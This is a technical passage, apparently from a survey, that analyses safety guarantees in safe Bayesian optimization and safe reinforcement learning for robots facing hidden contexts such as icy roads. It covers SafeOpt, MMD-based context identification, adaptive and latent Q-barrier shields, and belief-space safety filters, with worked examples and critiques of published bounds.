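The kernel $k$ is a measure of similarity between settings, which the designer chooses. The matrix $K_t$ holds the similarities among the settings tried so far, the vector $k_t(a)$ holds their similarities to $a$, and $\lambda$ is the assumed noise variance. SafeOpt treats $\mu_t(a)\pm\beta_t\sigma_t(a)$ as bounds on $f(a)$ and keeps the tightest bounds found so far, $\ell_t(a)$ and $u_t(a)$. Each round then has four steps, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* sets out in detail:

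1. Enlarge the safe set, using a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change with the distance $d$ between settings:
$$S_t=\bigcup_{a\in S_{t-1}}\{a' : \ell_t(a)-L\,d(a,a')\ge h\}.$$
2. Find the safe settings that could still be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound.
3. Find the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set if their true value were as high as their upper bound.
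4. From these two groups, try the setting with the widest interval, and update the predictions.

Suppose a car is safe as long as its spare grip doesn't fall below zero, and the model predicts 6 units of spare grip at 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 1.5. With $\beta=2$, the lower bound is 3 units. If spare grip falls by at most one unit per km/h, speeds up to 63 km/h are safe. With $\beta=4$, the lower bound is zero and the safe range ends at 60 km/h.

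The guarantee therefore depends on $\beta_t$. One valid choice is

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\tfrac1\delta\det\big(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_t\big)\Big)},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise and $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of $f$, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bounds then hold for all settings and all trials together, so no trial is unsafe. Under further conditions, SafeOpt also finds the best setting that it can reach safely. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a simpler variant without $L$, in which a setting is safe if its own lower bound clears the threshold.

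### When the context is known

For contexts that the learner can measure, designers add the context $c$ to the inputs of the Gaussian process. A common choice multiplies two similarities:

$$k\big((a,c),(a',c')\big)=k_A(a,a')\,k_C(c,c').$$

SafeOpt then needs only one change. It calculates the safe set for the current context alone, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes. A driver on a wet road uses measurements from both wet and dry roads, but may choose only speeds that the model certifies as safe on wet ones.

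How much one context reveals about another depends on the similarity $k_C$ assigns to them. If dry and wet roads have a similarity of 0.61, a precise measurement on a dry road reduces the standard deviation for the same speed on a wet road by about a fifth. If the similarity is 0.99, the reduction is 86%. If a designer wrongly gives dry road and ice a similarity of 0.99, fast trips on dry roads can make fast driving look safe on ice.

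### When the context is hidden

Baumann and Schön add a step that supplies the missing context:

1. A classifier takes an observation $y$ and estimates the probability $\hat p_c(y)$ of each context $c$, with an error margin $\Delta_c(y)$.
2. If $\hat p_c(y)-\Delta_c(y)$ exceeds a threshold $p_{\text{safe}}$, the algorithm accepts context $c$.
3. Otherwise the robot makes a test run with the safe starting policy, and the algorithm compares the run with stored runs from each known context. It accepts the context whose stored run matches. If none matches, it records a new context.
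4. SafeOpt carries out an experiment for the accepted context.

Each test run also adds a labeled observation to the classifier's training data. At first the classifier has no data, so every experiment needs a test run. Later a photograph may be enough to identify the context. The classifier uses the same formula as the Gaussian process prediction, with labels of 1 for context $c$ and 0 for any other context in place of the measurements.

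The third step can reveal a context that nobody listed in advance, such as the wet leaves in the previous section, but only if the algorithm makes a test run. If wet leaves look like dry asphalt in the camera image, the classifier may accept "dry" without a test run.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two runs, Baumann and Schön use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between probability distributions that can be estimated directly from samples. For a test run $x_1,\dots,x_r$ and a stored run $x'_1,\dots,x'_r$, the estimate of its square is

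$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac1{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac2{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x'_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each run, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the runs. With a characteristic kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For example, the brake test from earlier reads "grip" with probability 0.95 on dry road and 0.20 on ice. If two readings have similarity 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, the average similarity is 0.905 between two readings on dry road, 0.68 between two on ice, and 0.23 between one on dry road and one on ice. The squared MMD is therefore $0.905+0.68-2\times0.23=1.125$. The squared MMD can never exceed 2 when the kernel's values lie between 0 and 1.

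Two runs from the same context differ slightly by chance, so the algorithm accepts a match below a threshold. To guarantee that it also notices a different context, Baumann and Schön require any two contexts to have a squared MMD above

$$\eta=4\sqrt{\frac2r}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{\delta_{\text{MMD}}}}\right),$$

here for a kernel with values of at most 1, where $\delta_{\text{MMD}}$ is the permitted probability of error. For the brake test and an error of 5%, this takes about 350 readings. A driver who knows the test's odds needs only four, going fast after at least three "grip" readings, to keep both error rates below 5%. The formula demands so many because it has to work for any pair of distributions.

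### The assumptions

The safety theorem rests on six numbered assumptions:

1. The reward and the safety constraints are smooth functions of the settings, in the sense that their norms are bounded.
2. Each experiment yields measurements of the reward and the constraints, and large measurement errors are rare.
3. At least one known policy is safe in every context, with probability at least $1-\delta_{\text{safe}}$.
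4. Each context produces runs with stable statistics. Samples taken far enough apart in a run are nearly independent, and two runs from the same context rarely differ by much.
5. The probability of each context varies smoothly with the observation, and the designer knows a bound $\Gamma$ on its squared norm.
6. The observation matters for safety only through the context. Once the context is known, the image gives no further information about the danger.

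The definition of a context adds a seventh condition, the minimum difference $\eta$. Two road conditions that differ by less than $\eta$ may count as the same context, even if a certain speed is safe in only one of them.

The third assumption matters most, because the robot relies on the starting policy whenever it is unsure. The contexts must also differ by $\eta$ in runs made with this policy. Driving slowly without braking is safe on both ice and dry road, but it produces the same data on both, so the robot cannot tell them apart (see "What no method can guarantee"). Driving slowly with light brake tests could be both safe and informative.

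### What the theorem guarantees

Under these assumptions, Baumann and Schön prove a lower limit on the chance that an experiment breaks no safety constraint:

$$p_{\text{safe}}\;(1-\delta_{\text{safe}})\;(1-\delta_{\text{class}})\;(1-\delta_{\text{MMD}}).$$

The first factor is the lowest probability at which the classifier may accept a context. The second, third and fourth allow for failures of SafeOpt, of the classifier's error margin, and of identifying a context from a test run, respectively. With a threshold of 0.8 and all three error levels at 0.05, the guarantee is $0.8\times0.95\times0.95\times0.95$, or about 0.69. If the robot makes a test run, only the second and fourth factors apply, and the guarantee rises to 0.90.

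A guarantee that each experiment is safe with probability 0.69 allows an average of 314 unsafe experiments in 1,000. If failures were independent and occurred at that rate, the chance of completing all 1,000 safely would be about $10^{-164}$. For a 95% chance of no failure in 1,000 experiments, the risk per experiment would have to be about one in 20,000.

This count is somewhat too pessimistic, because SafeOpt's 5% covers a whole sequence of trials rather than each one. However, the errors allowed by the classifier's threshold do add up. If the classifier accepts contexts that are only 80% probable, it can be wrong in 200 of 1,000 experiments even if nothing else fails. Not every wrong context leads to an accident, since the chosen setting may be safe in the real context too, but the theorem doesn't account for this.

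Misidentifying the context can also corrupt later experiments. Suppose the algorithm mistakes a dry road for ice. SafeOpt then records the dry road's grip as a measurement on ice, and may certify higher speeds for ice as a result. The classifier's error margin allows for wrong labels, but the proof assumes that SafeOpt's own data are correctly labeled, so the 0.69 is no longer guaranteed after the first mistake.

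The threshold gives the least protection in rare contexts. The classifier's estimate of how probable a context is depends on how common that context is, as well as on the observation. If ice is present on 10% of trips and the camera shows nothing useful, a well-trained classifier gives "dry" a probability of 0.9 on every trip. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so the driver never tests and always drives fast, even on ice.

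In general, suppose the driver accepts "dry" only when the probability of ice is at most $1-p_{\text{safe}}$. If ice occurs with probability $p$, the false admission rate on ice can be as high as

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{safe}}}{p},$$

or 1 if this ratio exceeds 1. Keeping that rate below 5% when ice occurs on 10% of trips requires a threshold of 0.995. The theorem's notation suggests a per-context guarantee, but when the classifier decides, the guarantee is an average over the contexts that could have produced the observation. The test run has no such weakness, because its error rates hold in each context separately.

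### Errors in the classifier's margin

The published error margin doesn't follow from its proof. With both error levels equal to $\delta$, it has the form

$$\Delta_c(y)=\varrho(y)\left[\sqrt\Gamma+\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln D-2\ln\delta}\right]+m\,w(y),$$

where $n$ is the number of labeled observations and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the classifier smooths its estimates. The factor $\varrho(y)$ is the Gaussian process standard deviation at $y$, with $n\lambda$ as the noise variance, and $w(y)$ is the total weight that the classifier gives to its training labels, close to 1 for familiar observations. The term with $\sqrt\Gamma$ covers the shortage of data. The constant $s_1$ covers the fact that labels show only which context occurred and never how probable it was, while $s_2$ and $m$ cover wrong labels. Four quantities are wrong, in the preprint as well as in the journal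 version:

| Quantity | As printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $s_2$, for $\delta=0.05$ | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| $D$, when $n\lambda<1$ | $\det(K+I)$ | $\det\big(I+K/(n\lambda)\big)$ |
| $m$ | $1-\delta$ | $\delta$ |

The constant $s_1$ can't be smaller than the standard deviation of a label, which is 1/2 when both outcomes are equally likely. The printed value is the square of the correct one, and $s_2$ has the same error. The expression for $D$ also omits a division by $n\lambda$ that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* includes when it restates the original theorem.

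The error in $m$ has the largest effect. A label is wrong with probability $\delta$, so the average labeling error is $\delta$, but the printed formula uses $1-\delta$. For a familiar observation and $\delta=0.05$, this makes the margin at least about 0.95 and keeps the lower bound at or below about 0.05, so the classifier could never pass a threshold of 0.8. It did pass in the simulations, so the software presumably used a different formula. Even the corrected $m$ works only if no training label has a negative weight. Otherwise $w(y)$ must sum the absolute values of the weights.

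An idealized case shows how much the other constants matter. Suppose the classifier has 312 correctly labeled images, divided equally among three contexts. Images of the same context are identical, and images of different contexts have no similarity. With $\lambda=0.0001$, $\Gamma=2$ and a kernel of at most 1, correcting only $m$ gives a lower bound of 0.75 for the right context. Correcting all four quantities reduces the bound to 0.44, and raising it above 0.8 would take about 4,600 images. The corrections leave the overall method intact, but the robot would need to continue test runs for much longer.

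### The pendulum experiments

Baumann and Schön tested the algorithm on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven horizontal arm with a pole hinged to its end. The controller had to keep the pole upright and failed if the pole dropped. Before each experiment, a random number generator chose whether the pole carried no weight or one of two weights. A smartphone camera photographed the weight. SafeOpt tuned one of the controller's four parameters. In a test run, the robot ran the safe controller and added a signal of changing frequency to make the pendulum's response more informative.

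In the hardware experiment, the pole never dropped, and every test run identified the correct context. This result is mainly evidence for the test runs, because the classifier contributed less. After all 312 images, its confidence exceeded 70% for only one of the two weights. Some of its predictions were wrong, especially when it had few images, but these had wide error margins.

The test runs identified the conditions correctly, but the theory doesn't guarantee that result. Baumann and Schön calculate that 2,500 samples are enough to guarantee that the test can distinguish the second weight from the other two conditions, but that the same guarantee for the first weight and no weight would take about 350,000. The test uses only every 50th sample, to make the samples nearly independent, which leaves 50 out of 2,500. For 50 samples and an error of 5%, the formula requires a squared MMD of almost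 3, above the maximum of 2, so the guarantee can't apply to a test of this length.

In simulation, the context was a change in the pole's mass and length, and the algorithm received a noisy measurement of the weight's height instead of an image. The threshold was 0.8, and each method ran 1,000 SafeOpt experiments of 12.5 seconds.

| Method | Failures | Experiment time |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, ignoring the context | 55 | About 3.5 hours |
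| SafeOpt with a test run every time | 0 | About 7 hours |
| SafeOpt with the classifier, and test runs when in doubt | 0 | Between the two |

The classifier had saved some time by the end, and should save more in longer runs because it needs the most tests at the beginning. If the 1,000 experiments are representative, zero failures imply with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, far below the 31% the theorem allows. But the contexts in this simulation were easy to tell apart, and the evidence comes from one kind of machine.

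A second simulation made the contexts harder to distinguish. The five possible heights were 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Baumann and Schön ran 2,000 experiments for each of five thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the threshold reduced the number of wrong classifications, but it also reduced the number accepted, which meant more test runs. The widely separated heights caused no errors even at a threshold of 0.5, while a height of 2.75 caused relatively many. The limit on distinguishing contexts explains this difference. With one measurement, the total variation distance between heights of 2.75 and 2.875 is only 0.47, so the two error rates of any rule for telling them apart must add up to at least 0.53.

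The contexts that Baumann and Schön describe as "gradually changing" differ in height from one to the next, but the height stays constant within each experiment, so the test doesn't cover a context that drifts over time. Confusing two very similar heights is often harmless, since the same controller settings are likely to be safe for both. It becomes dangerous when settings that are safe at one height are unsafe at the other.

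Recognizing a context from images alone can take much more data. On a set of German traffic signs, the classifier's lower bound barely reached 50% after 1,000 training images. After 10,000, it could reliably identify some of the ten signs but not others. This test left out the part of the margin that covers wrong labels, so the complete margin would be wider.

### Where SafeOpt's implementations lose the guarantee

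The factor $1-\delta_{\text{safe}}$ in the theorem assumes that SafeOpt uses a valid $\beta_t$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that all previous implementations known to its authors replaced the formula for $\beta_t$ with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests one likely reason, which is that the first valid formula gave very wide bounds and an improved one was hard to calculate. A constant may work well in practice, but the proof no longer applies. Baumann and Schön left most settings of the official SafeOpt code unchanged, and its developers used $\beta=2$ in their own experiments, so the pendulum results probably lack this part of the guarantee too.

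To measure the consequences, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. With $\beta=2$, the function went outside its supposed bounds at one or more points in an average of 27% of data sets. The paper then ran each algorithm 10,000 times on every function, with 20 trials per run. In the table, $B$ is the norm bound given to SafeOpt, and the last column shows how far the final setting's value rose from the safety threshold toward the best possible value.

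| Method | Runs with a violation | The same, on the worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

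The valid formula prevented violations when SafeOpt received the correct norm, but nearly a third of runs never started exploring. Doubling the norm bound raised that share to two-thirds. With $\beta=2$, fewer than 4% of all runs had a violation, but more than a quarter of the runs on one function did. The average hides that function's higher violation rate, much as it hides a rare context.

LoSBO, the paper's own repair, no longer uses the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. After a trial at $a_{t-1}$ with result $y_{t-1}$, it adds every setting $a$ for which

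$$y_{t-1}-E-L\,d(a_{t-1},a)\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. If a car shows 4 units of spare grip at 60 km/h, the measurement is off by at most one unit and grip falls by at most one unit per km/h, speeds up to 63 are safe. Given correct values of $E$ and $L$, this holds with certainty. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a designer can adjust $\beta$ freely. In return, LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best setting it could safely reach.

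A second repair estimates the norm during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) introduced an early version. The newer method, from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far and uses a norm larger than most of theirs as its estimate. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, it underestimated the norms of two, well within the permitted 10%. On a real Furuta pendulum, it improved the controller over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. Its safety proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The paper acknowledges that this is a prior belief about the unknown function, so the method still depends on a guess, though about a distribution rather than a single number.

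Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications of safe optimization still set $\beta$ to a constant, and that one study traced its safety violations to badly chosen Gaussian process settings. The repairs also assume that every measurement comes from the function it is attributed to, so they can't prevent errors when a robot misidentifies the context.

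## Inferring the context during operation and filtering actions

Baumann and Schön's robot has to interrupt its task for a test run whenever its camera image leaves too much doubt about the context. Ordinary operation also provides evidence about the hidden context, because the context affects how the environment responds to each action. Kwon and colleagues' shield therefore estimates the context from the robot's recent movements, predicts where each proposed action would lead, and blocks actions that would bring the robot too close to a violation.

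### Function encoders and the adaptive shield

The estimate comes from a *function encoder*, a set of neural networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ whose weighted sum predicts the next state:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Engineers train these networks, called basis functions, in advance on data from many contexts. During operation the networks stay fixed and only the weights $b_i$ change. The shield chooses the weights that best fit the recent transitions by least squares:

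$$b=\arg\min_b\ \sum_{j<t}\Big\|\,s_{j+1}-\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_j,a_j)\Big\|^2 .$$

With few basis functions, this takes little computation. The weights also describe the context, so the policy takes them as input alongside the state.

Suppose a car's deceleration is a weighted sum of two basis functions of the pedal pressure $a$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The functions are $g_1=a$ and $g_2=\max(0,\,a-0.2)$. On a dry road the car decelerates at $10a$ metres per second squared. On ice it does the same up to a pressure of 0.2, after which the tires slide and it decelerates at 2 however hard the driver presses. If the car decelerates at 1 for a pressure of 0.1 and at 2 for a pressure of 0.5, least squares gives the weights 10 and −10, which describe ice. If the two readings are 1 and 5, the weights are 10 and 0, which describe a dry road. Two readings are therefore enough to predict the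 effect of full braking, which the driver has never tried.

At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is so far from every hazard that no single action could cause a violation, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, draw several candidate actions from the policy.
3. Predict the next state for each candidate.
4. Give each candidate a safety score, $\nu(\hat s_{t+1})-2L\,\Gamma_t$.
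5. If any scores are positive, choose at random among the highest of them. If none are, take the candidate with the highest score anyway.

Here $\nu$ is the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed, and $L$ limits how fast it can change. Conformal prediction uses errors from the same episode to set the error margin $\Gamma_t$, which aims to cover 98% of prediction errors. The score subtracts the error margin twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle can be wrong. With $L=1$, a candidate with a predicted safety margin of 30 centimetres passes if the error margin is 10 centimetres and fails if it is 20.

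The fifth step lacks the kind of certified fallback that Wan and colleagues require. When every candidate action fails, the robot takes the least bad one, which may still cause a violation.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $d$ be the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin, and $e$ the share of steps at which no safe action is available. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for each hidden parameter, the long-run violation rate is at most

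$$d+e\,(1-d).$$

When a safe action is available, a violation requires a prediction failure, which has probability at most $d$. When none is available, the proof assumes that a violation is certain. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the bound, $(1-e)\,d+e$. The proof also assumes that the shield draws enough candidates to find a safe action if there is one, and that prediction failures are no more common when a safe action is available than when none is. Without the second assumption, the bound is $d+e$, which is almost the same when both numbers are small.

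With $d=0.02$, the bound is 2% if a safe action is always available and 6.9% if no safe action is available at one step in 20. But the theorem allows $e$ to be anything from 0 to 1, and at $e=1$ the bound is 100%, which holds for any policy. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing $e=0$ would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. An engineer could measure $e$ in familiar contexts, but it may be higher in a new one.

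The actions the shield allows also affect $e$. The shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so it can approve each action as a car speeds toward an obstacle, until the car cannot brake in time and no safe action is left.

### Tests on simulated robots

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two simulated robots, called Point and Car, which had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle without breaking a safety limit. In each training episode, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction were each between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values. In the final tests, the multipliers were outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and most tasks had extra hazards. The researchers compared the shield with six existing safe learning algorithms that received the true parameters, which the shield had to infer. They trained each method with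 three random seeds and tested each resulting policy for 100 episodes.

In these tests, the full method had high reward and few violations on all tasks. Two of the baselines, CPO and Saute, also had few violations but got lower reward. The full method includes a training penalty that discourages actions with high expected cost, so comparing it with the baselines doesn't show how much inferring the context helps on its own.

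Results from the end of training help separate the effects of the two parts. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation for PPO-Lag, a common algorithm that subtracts an adjustable multiple of the cost from the reward. The shield chose among 10 candidate actions.

| Task | PPO-Lag, true parameters | With the penalty | With the penalty and the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 |
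| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 |

The full method had fewer violations than plain PPO-Lag in seven of the eight tasks, but adding the shield to the penalty reduced violations in only two. With RCPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments, the full method had fewer violations than the baseline in four tasks and more in the other four. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so the tables give little evidence that the shield itself helps within the training range. The shield may help more outside that range, where the penalty has not shaped the policy.

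Increasing the number of candidate actions from 5 to 50 brought no consistent improvement, even though drawing more should make it easier to find a safe one. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors. With many candidates, the highest-scoring action may be one whose danger the model has underestimated.

On data from outside the training range, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as models that received the true parameters. But acting safely in many contexts is still difficult when the parameters are known. For the Point robot, the baselines' total cost during training was 18.0 with fixed physics and 38.4 with varying physics, even though they received the true parameters.

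The full method made episodes take 5% to 45% longer, depending on the task. The first step of the procedure limits this slowdown, since the shield had to check candidate actions at only 7% to 29% of time steps.

### Networks that adapt from their history

A function encoder adapts by refitting a few weights, whereas *in-context reinforcement learning* adapts without refitting any. The network receives the history of its interaction with the environment, including earlier episodes, and training on many tasks teaches it to change its behavior as that history grows.

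Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety limit. Their method, SCARED, includes past costs in the history and also tells the network how much cost it may still incur. It seeks the highest total reward over $K$ episodes in a new task while keeping the expected cost of every episode within a budget $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E_\pi[G_k]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[C_k]\le\xi\ \text{ for every }k,$$

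where $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$. Training penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget, and the penalty grows with the worst excess. Without this rule, a single penalty for all episodes would also discourage spending in episodes that were already within the budget. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the training procedure settles only on policies that solve this problem. But training can enforce the budget only on tasks available at the time, so the proof doesn't show that the network will keep to it in an unfamiliar one.

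In one experiment, an agent had to find a goal on a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles. It could sense only its own position and detected an obstacle only by stepping on it, which incurred a cost of 1. The obstacles and the goal were mostly near the center, where the agent started, during training and mostly near the edge during testing. Over successive test episodes, the agent earned more reward and hit fewer obstacles without any change to its parameters. It also explored more boldly when it had a larger cost budget. Two methods that update their parameters during testing did not adjust their exploration to the budget.

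A cost budget suits harm that is small and repeatable, such as a bump. With a budget of zero, the agent could learn nothing on this grid, because any unvisited cell might contain an obstacle. Sridharan and Yoo's learner gets stuck in the same way when its known safe actions reveal nothing about the others.

### The latent Q-barrier

Telling a network its budget doesn't ensure that it stays within it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a shield to SCARED. At each step, the shield calculates the remaining budget $B_t$, which is the original budget minus the costs so far. Four networks called cost critics then predict how much cost the rest of the episode will bring if the agent takes action $a$. The shield uses the highest of the four predictions, $\hat Q(z_t,a)$, where $z_t$ is a summary of the current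 state and the history. The action's margin is

$$m_t(a)=B_t-\hat Q(z_t,a).$$

An action with a negative margin would overspend the budget, according to the critics. The shield makes such actions less likely by multiplying their weights by $e^{m_t(a)}$, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and three equally likely actions have predicted costs of 1.5, 3 and 5. Their weights become 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent still chooses one of the two overspending actions 29% of the time. A stricter version excludes overspending actions if any other action remains. The two versions performed similarly in most tests, but the stricter one led to higher costs in one test, probably because its predictions were poor.

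The paper's main theorem describes how the margin can shrink in one step. Let $M_{t+1}$ be the margin of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost at the next step. Then

$$M_{t+1}\ \ge\ m_t(a_t)-\Delta_t-L_Q\,\varepsilon .$$

The first error term, $\Delta_t$, measures inconsistency between successive cost predictions. Suppose 5 units of budget remain and the critics predict a total cost of 3 for an action, which leaves a margin of 2. The action costs 1, and the lowest predicted cost from the next state onward is 2.5. The total is then 3.5 instead of 3, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.5 and the margin falls to 1.5. The second error term covers mistakes in predicting the next summary $z_{t+1}$. These mistakes are at most $\varepsilon$ in size, and $L_Q$ limits how much they can change the predicted cost.

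If the margin starts at zero or above, the cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum of these error terms over the episode, plus the extra predicted cost from not always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. An average error of 0.02 per step would allow an excess of 10 over 500 steps. In a related check on the trained critics, successive predictions were consistent in 70% to 90% of transitions, so the errors are not negligible. Kwon and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't certify the safety of the running system.

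They tested the shield on five benchmarks with a range of budgets. The table shows how it changed SCARED's results.

| Benchmark | Total reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with invisible obstacles | +54% | −44% |
| Point robot with invisible obstacles | +36% | −2% |
| Car robot with invisible obstacles | +10% | −1% |
| Ant (a legged robot) | +31% | −74% |
| HalfCheetah (a legged robot) | −39% | −81% |

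The HalfCheetah had the largest prediction errors, which may have made the shield too cautious. Across all five benchmarks, average costs exceeded the budget only when the budget was close to zero.

For the Point and Car robots, shielding changed the average cost only slightly, but it changed when the costs occurred. The shielded agents started with higher costs than plain SCARED and had lower ones only from the third episode (Point) or the second (Car). The paper's safety condition permits this because it limits the average cost over all episodes, while SCARED's condition applies to each episode separately. An agent can therefore exceed the limit while it knows little about its surroundings and compensate with lower costs later.

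### Filters that act on a belief

A shield can also track which contexts remain possible instead of relying on one estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen, Junges and Topcu, 2023) presents an early version, which tracks all the states consistent with the observations so far. It allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterward, whichever of those states is the real one. Building this shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Like the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues, it forbids fast driving on the icy road until an observation rules out ice.

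*Belief-space safety filters* replace the set of possibilities with probabilities and ignore unlikely ones. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, describes one for a car that meets a person crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider, and the car updates its belief $b$ about this from the person's movements. Let $x$ be the positions and speeds of both, and $g(x)$ a safety margin that is negative in a collision or if the car leaves the road. The filter approximates a value function that satisfies

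$$V(x,b)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\ \min_{w\in W(x,b)}V(x',b')\Big\}.$$

The car chooses its action $u$ to maximize safety, and the person's action $w$ is the worst for safety in the set $W(x,b)$. That set contains every movement open to any type of person whose probability is at least a threshold $\tau$. If $V$ is not negative, the car can stay safe as long as the person's movements stay within the set. The formula includes the next belief $b'$, so the filter accounts for evidence the car will gather soon and can restrict the car less now.

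In 1,000 simulated trials against a person trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that had no beliefs and had to prepare for every movement at all times, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. In theory, this more cautious filter should be at least as safe, but both filters are neural approximations, and the harder worst-case problem may also have been harder to learn.

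Like the acceptance threshold in Baumann and Schön's method, this one can remove a danger that is real but rare. Hu's car used $\tau=0.2$ to tell a pedestrian from a rider. With the same threshold, even a driver who starts with a 50% belief in ice can dismiss it too soon, because one "grip" reading from the brake test lowers the belief to 17%, and this reading occurs on 20% of icy roads. A designer who knows the test's odds can choose a safer threshold. With an initial belief $\pi$ in ice, the chance that the belief ever falls below $\tau$ on an icy road is at most

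$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\tau}{\pi\,(1-\tau)},$$

however many readings the driver takes. This follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. Keeping the chance below 5% requires a threshold of about 0.048 for a driver who starts at 50%, and about 0.0055 for one who starts at 10%.

### Separating inference errors from filter errors

A belief-space filter can fail because the belief is wrong or because the neural network approximates $V$ badly. Hu used 20,000 simulated runs to find out which was more common. The person's movements left the set $W$ in 475 runs, and 338 of these (71%) ended unsafely. In the other 19,525 runs, where the inference held, 100 (0.5%) ended unsafely. With 438 failures in total, a standard statistical bound gives a certified safety rate of 97.34%. The usual way to raise this figure is to require a larger value of $V$ everywhere, which restricts the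 car even where its inference is reliable.

Hu's method instead trains a classifier to predict, from the starting situation, whether the inference will hold throughout the run. The car uses the filter only if the classifier predicts that it will, and otherwise hands control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. In 20,000 new runs from accepted starting situations, 107 were unsafe, which certifies a safety rate of 99.21%. The inference had failed in 101 of them. Unsafe runs with correct inference also fell from 100 to 6, so the classifier seems to exclude situations that are difficult for other reasons too.

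The certificate doesn't cover the situations that the car refuses, which were about 5% of those in a separate test, so overall safety also depends on what takes over in them. It applies to 10-second runs against one fixed way of behaving. Because it averages over all runs, it can also hide a high failure rate with a rare type of person. If one person in 20 were a Segway rider, an average failure rate of 0.79% would allow up to 16% of encounters with riders to end unsafely.

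People can also influence what the car infers about them. In the trials, the simulated person learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief nearly uniform, which delayed the evidence the car needed.

### Caution that relaxes as evidence grows

A learner can also start cautiously and relax as its estimate of the context improves. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) does this for policies trained in simulation. One network estimates the context from $N$ observed transitions. Other networks predict the whole distribution of future costs rather than only its average, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning. This differs from distributionally robust methods, which plan for the worst model in a set. The policy's choice of action is based only on the worst part of the predicted cost distribution,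 above a level $\eta$. At $\eta=0.9$ it uses the worst tenth of outcomes, and at $\eta=0$ it uses the ordinary average.

Let $\epsilon(N)$ be the average error in the estimated context after $N$ transitions. Han and Feng show that a policy trained to meet a cost limit $\xi$ and deployed without extra caution has an expected cost of at most

$$\xi+L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $L_c$ limits how fast the cost changes with the estimate. If extra caution lowers the cost by $\Delta_c(\eta)$, the limit holds whenever $\Delta_c(\eta)\ge L_c\,\epsilon(N)$. They also state that a suitable $\eta$ exists once $N$ exceeds some minimum. Nothing in the theorem covers the period before that minimum, and engineers have to estimate all these quantities in simulation.

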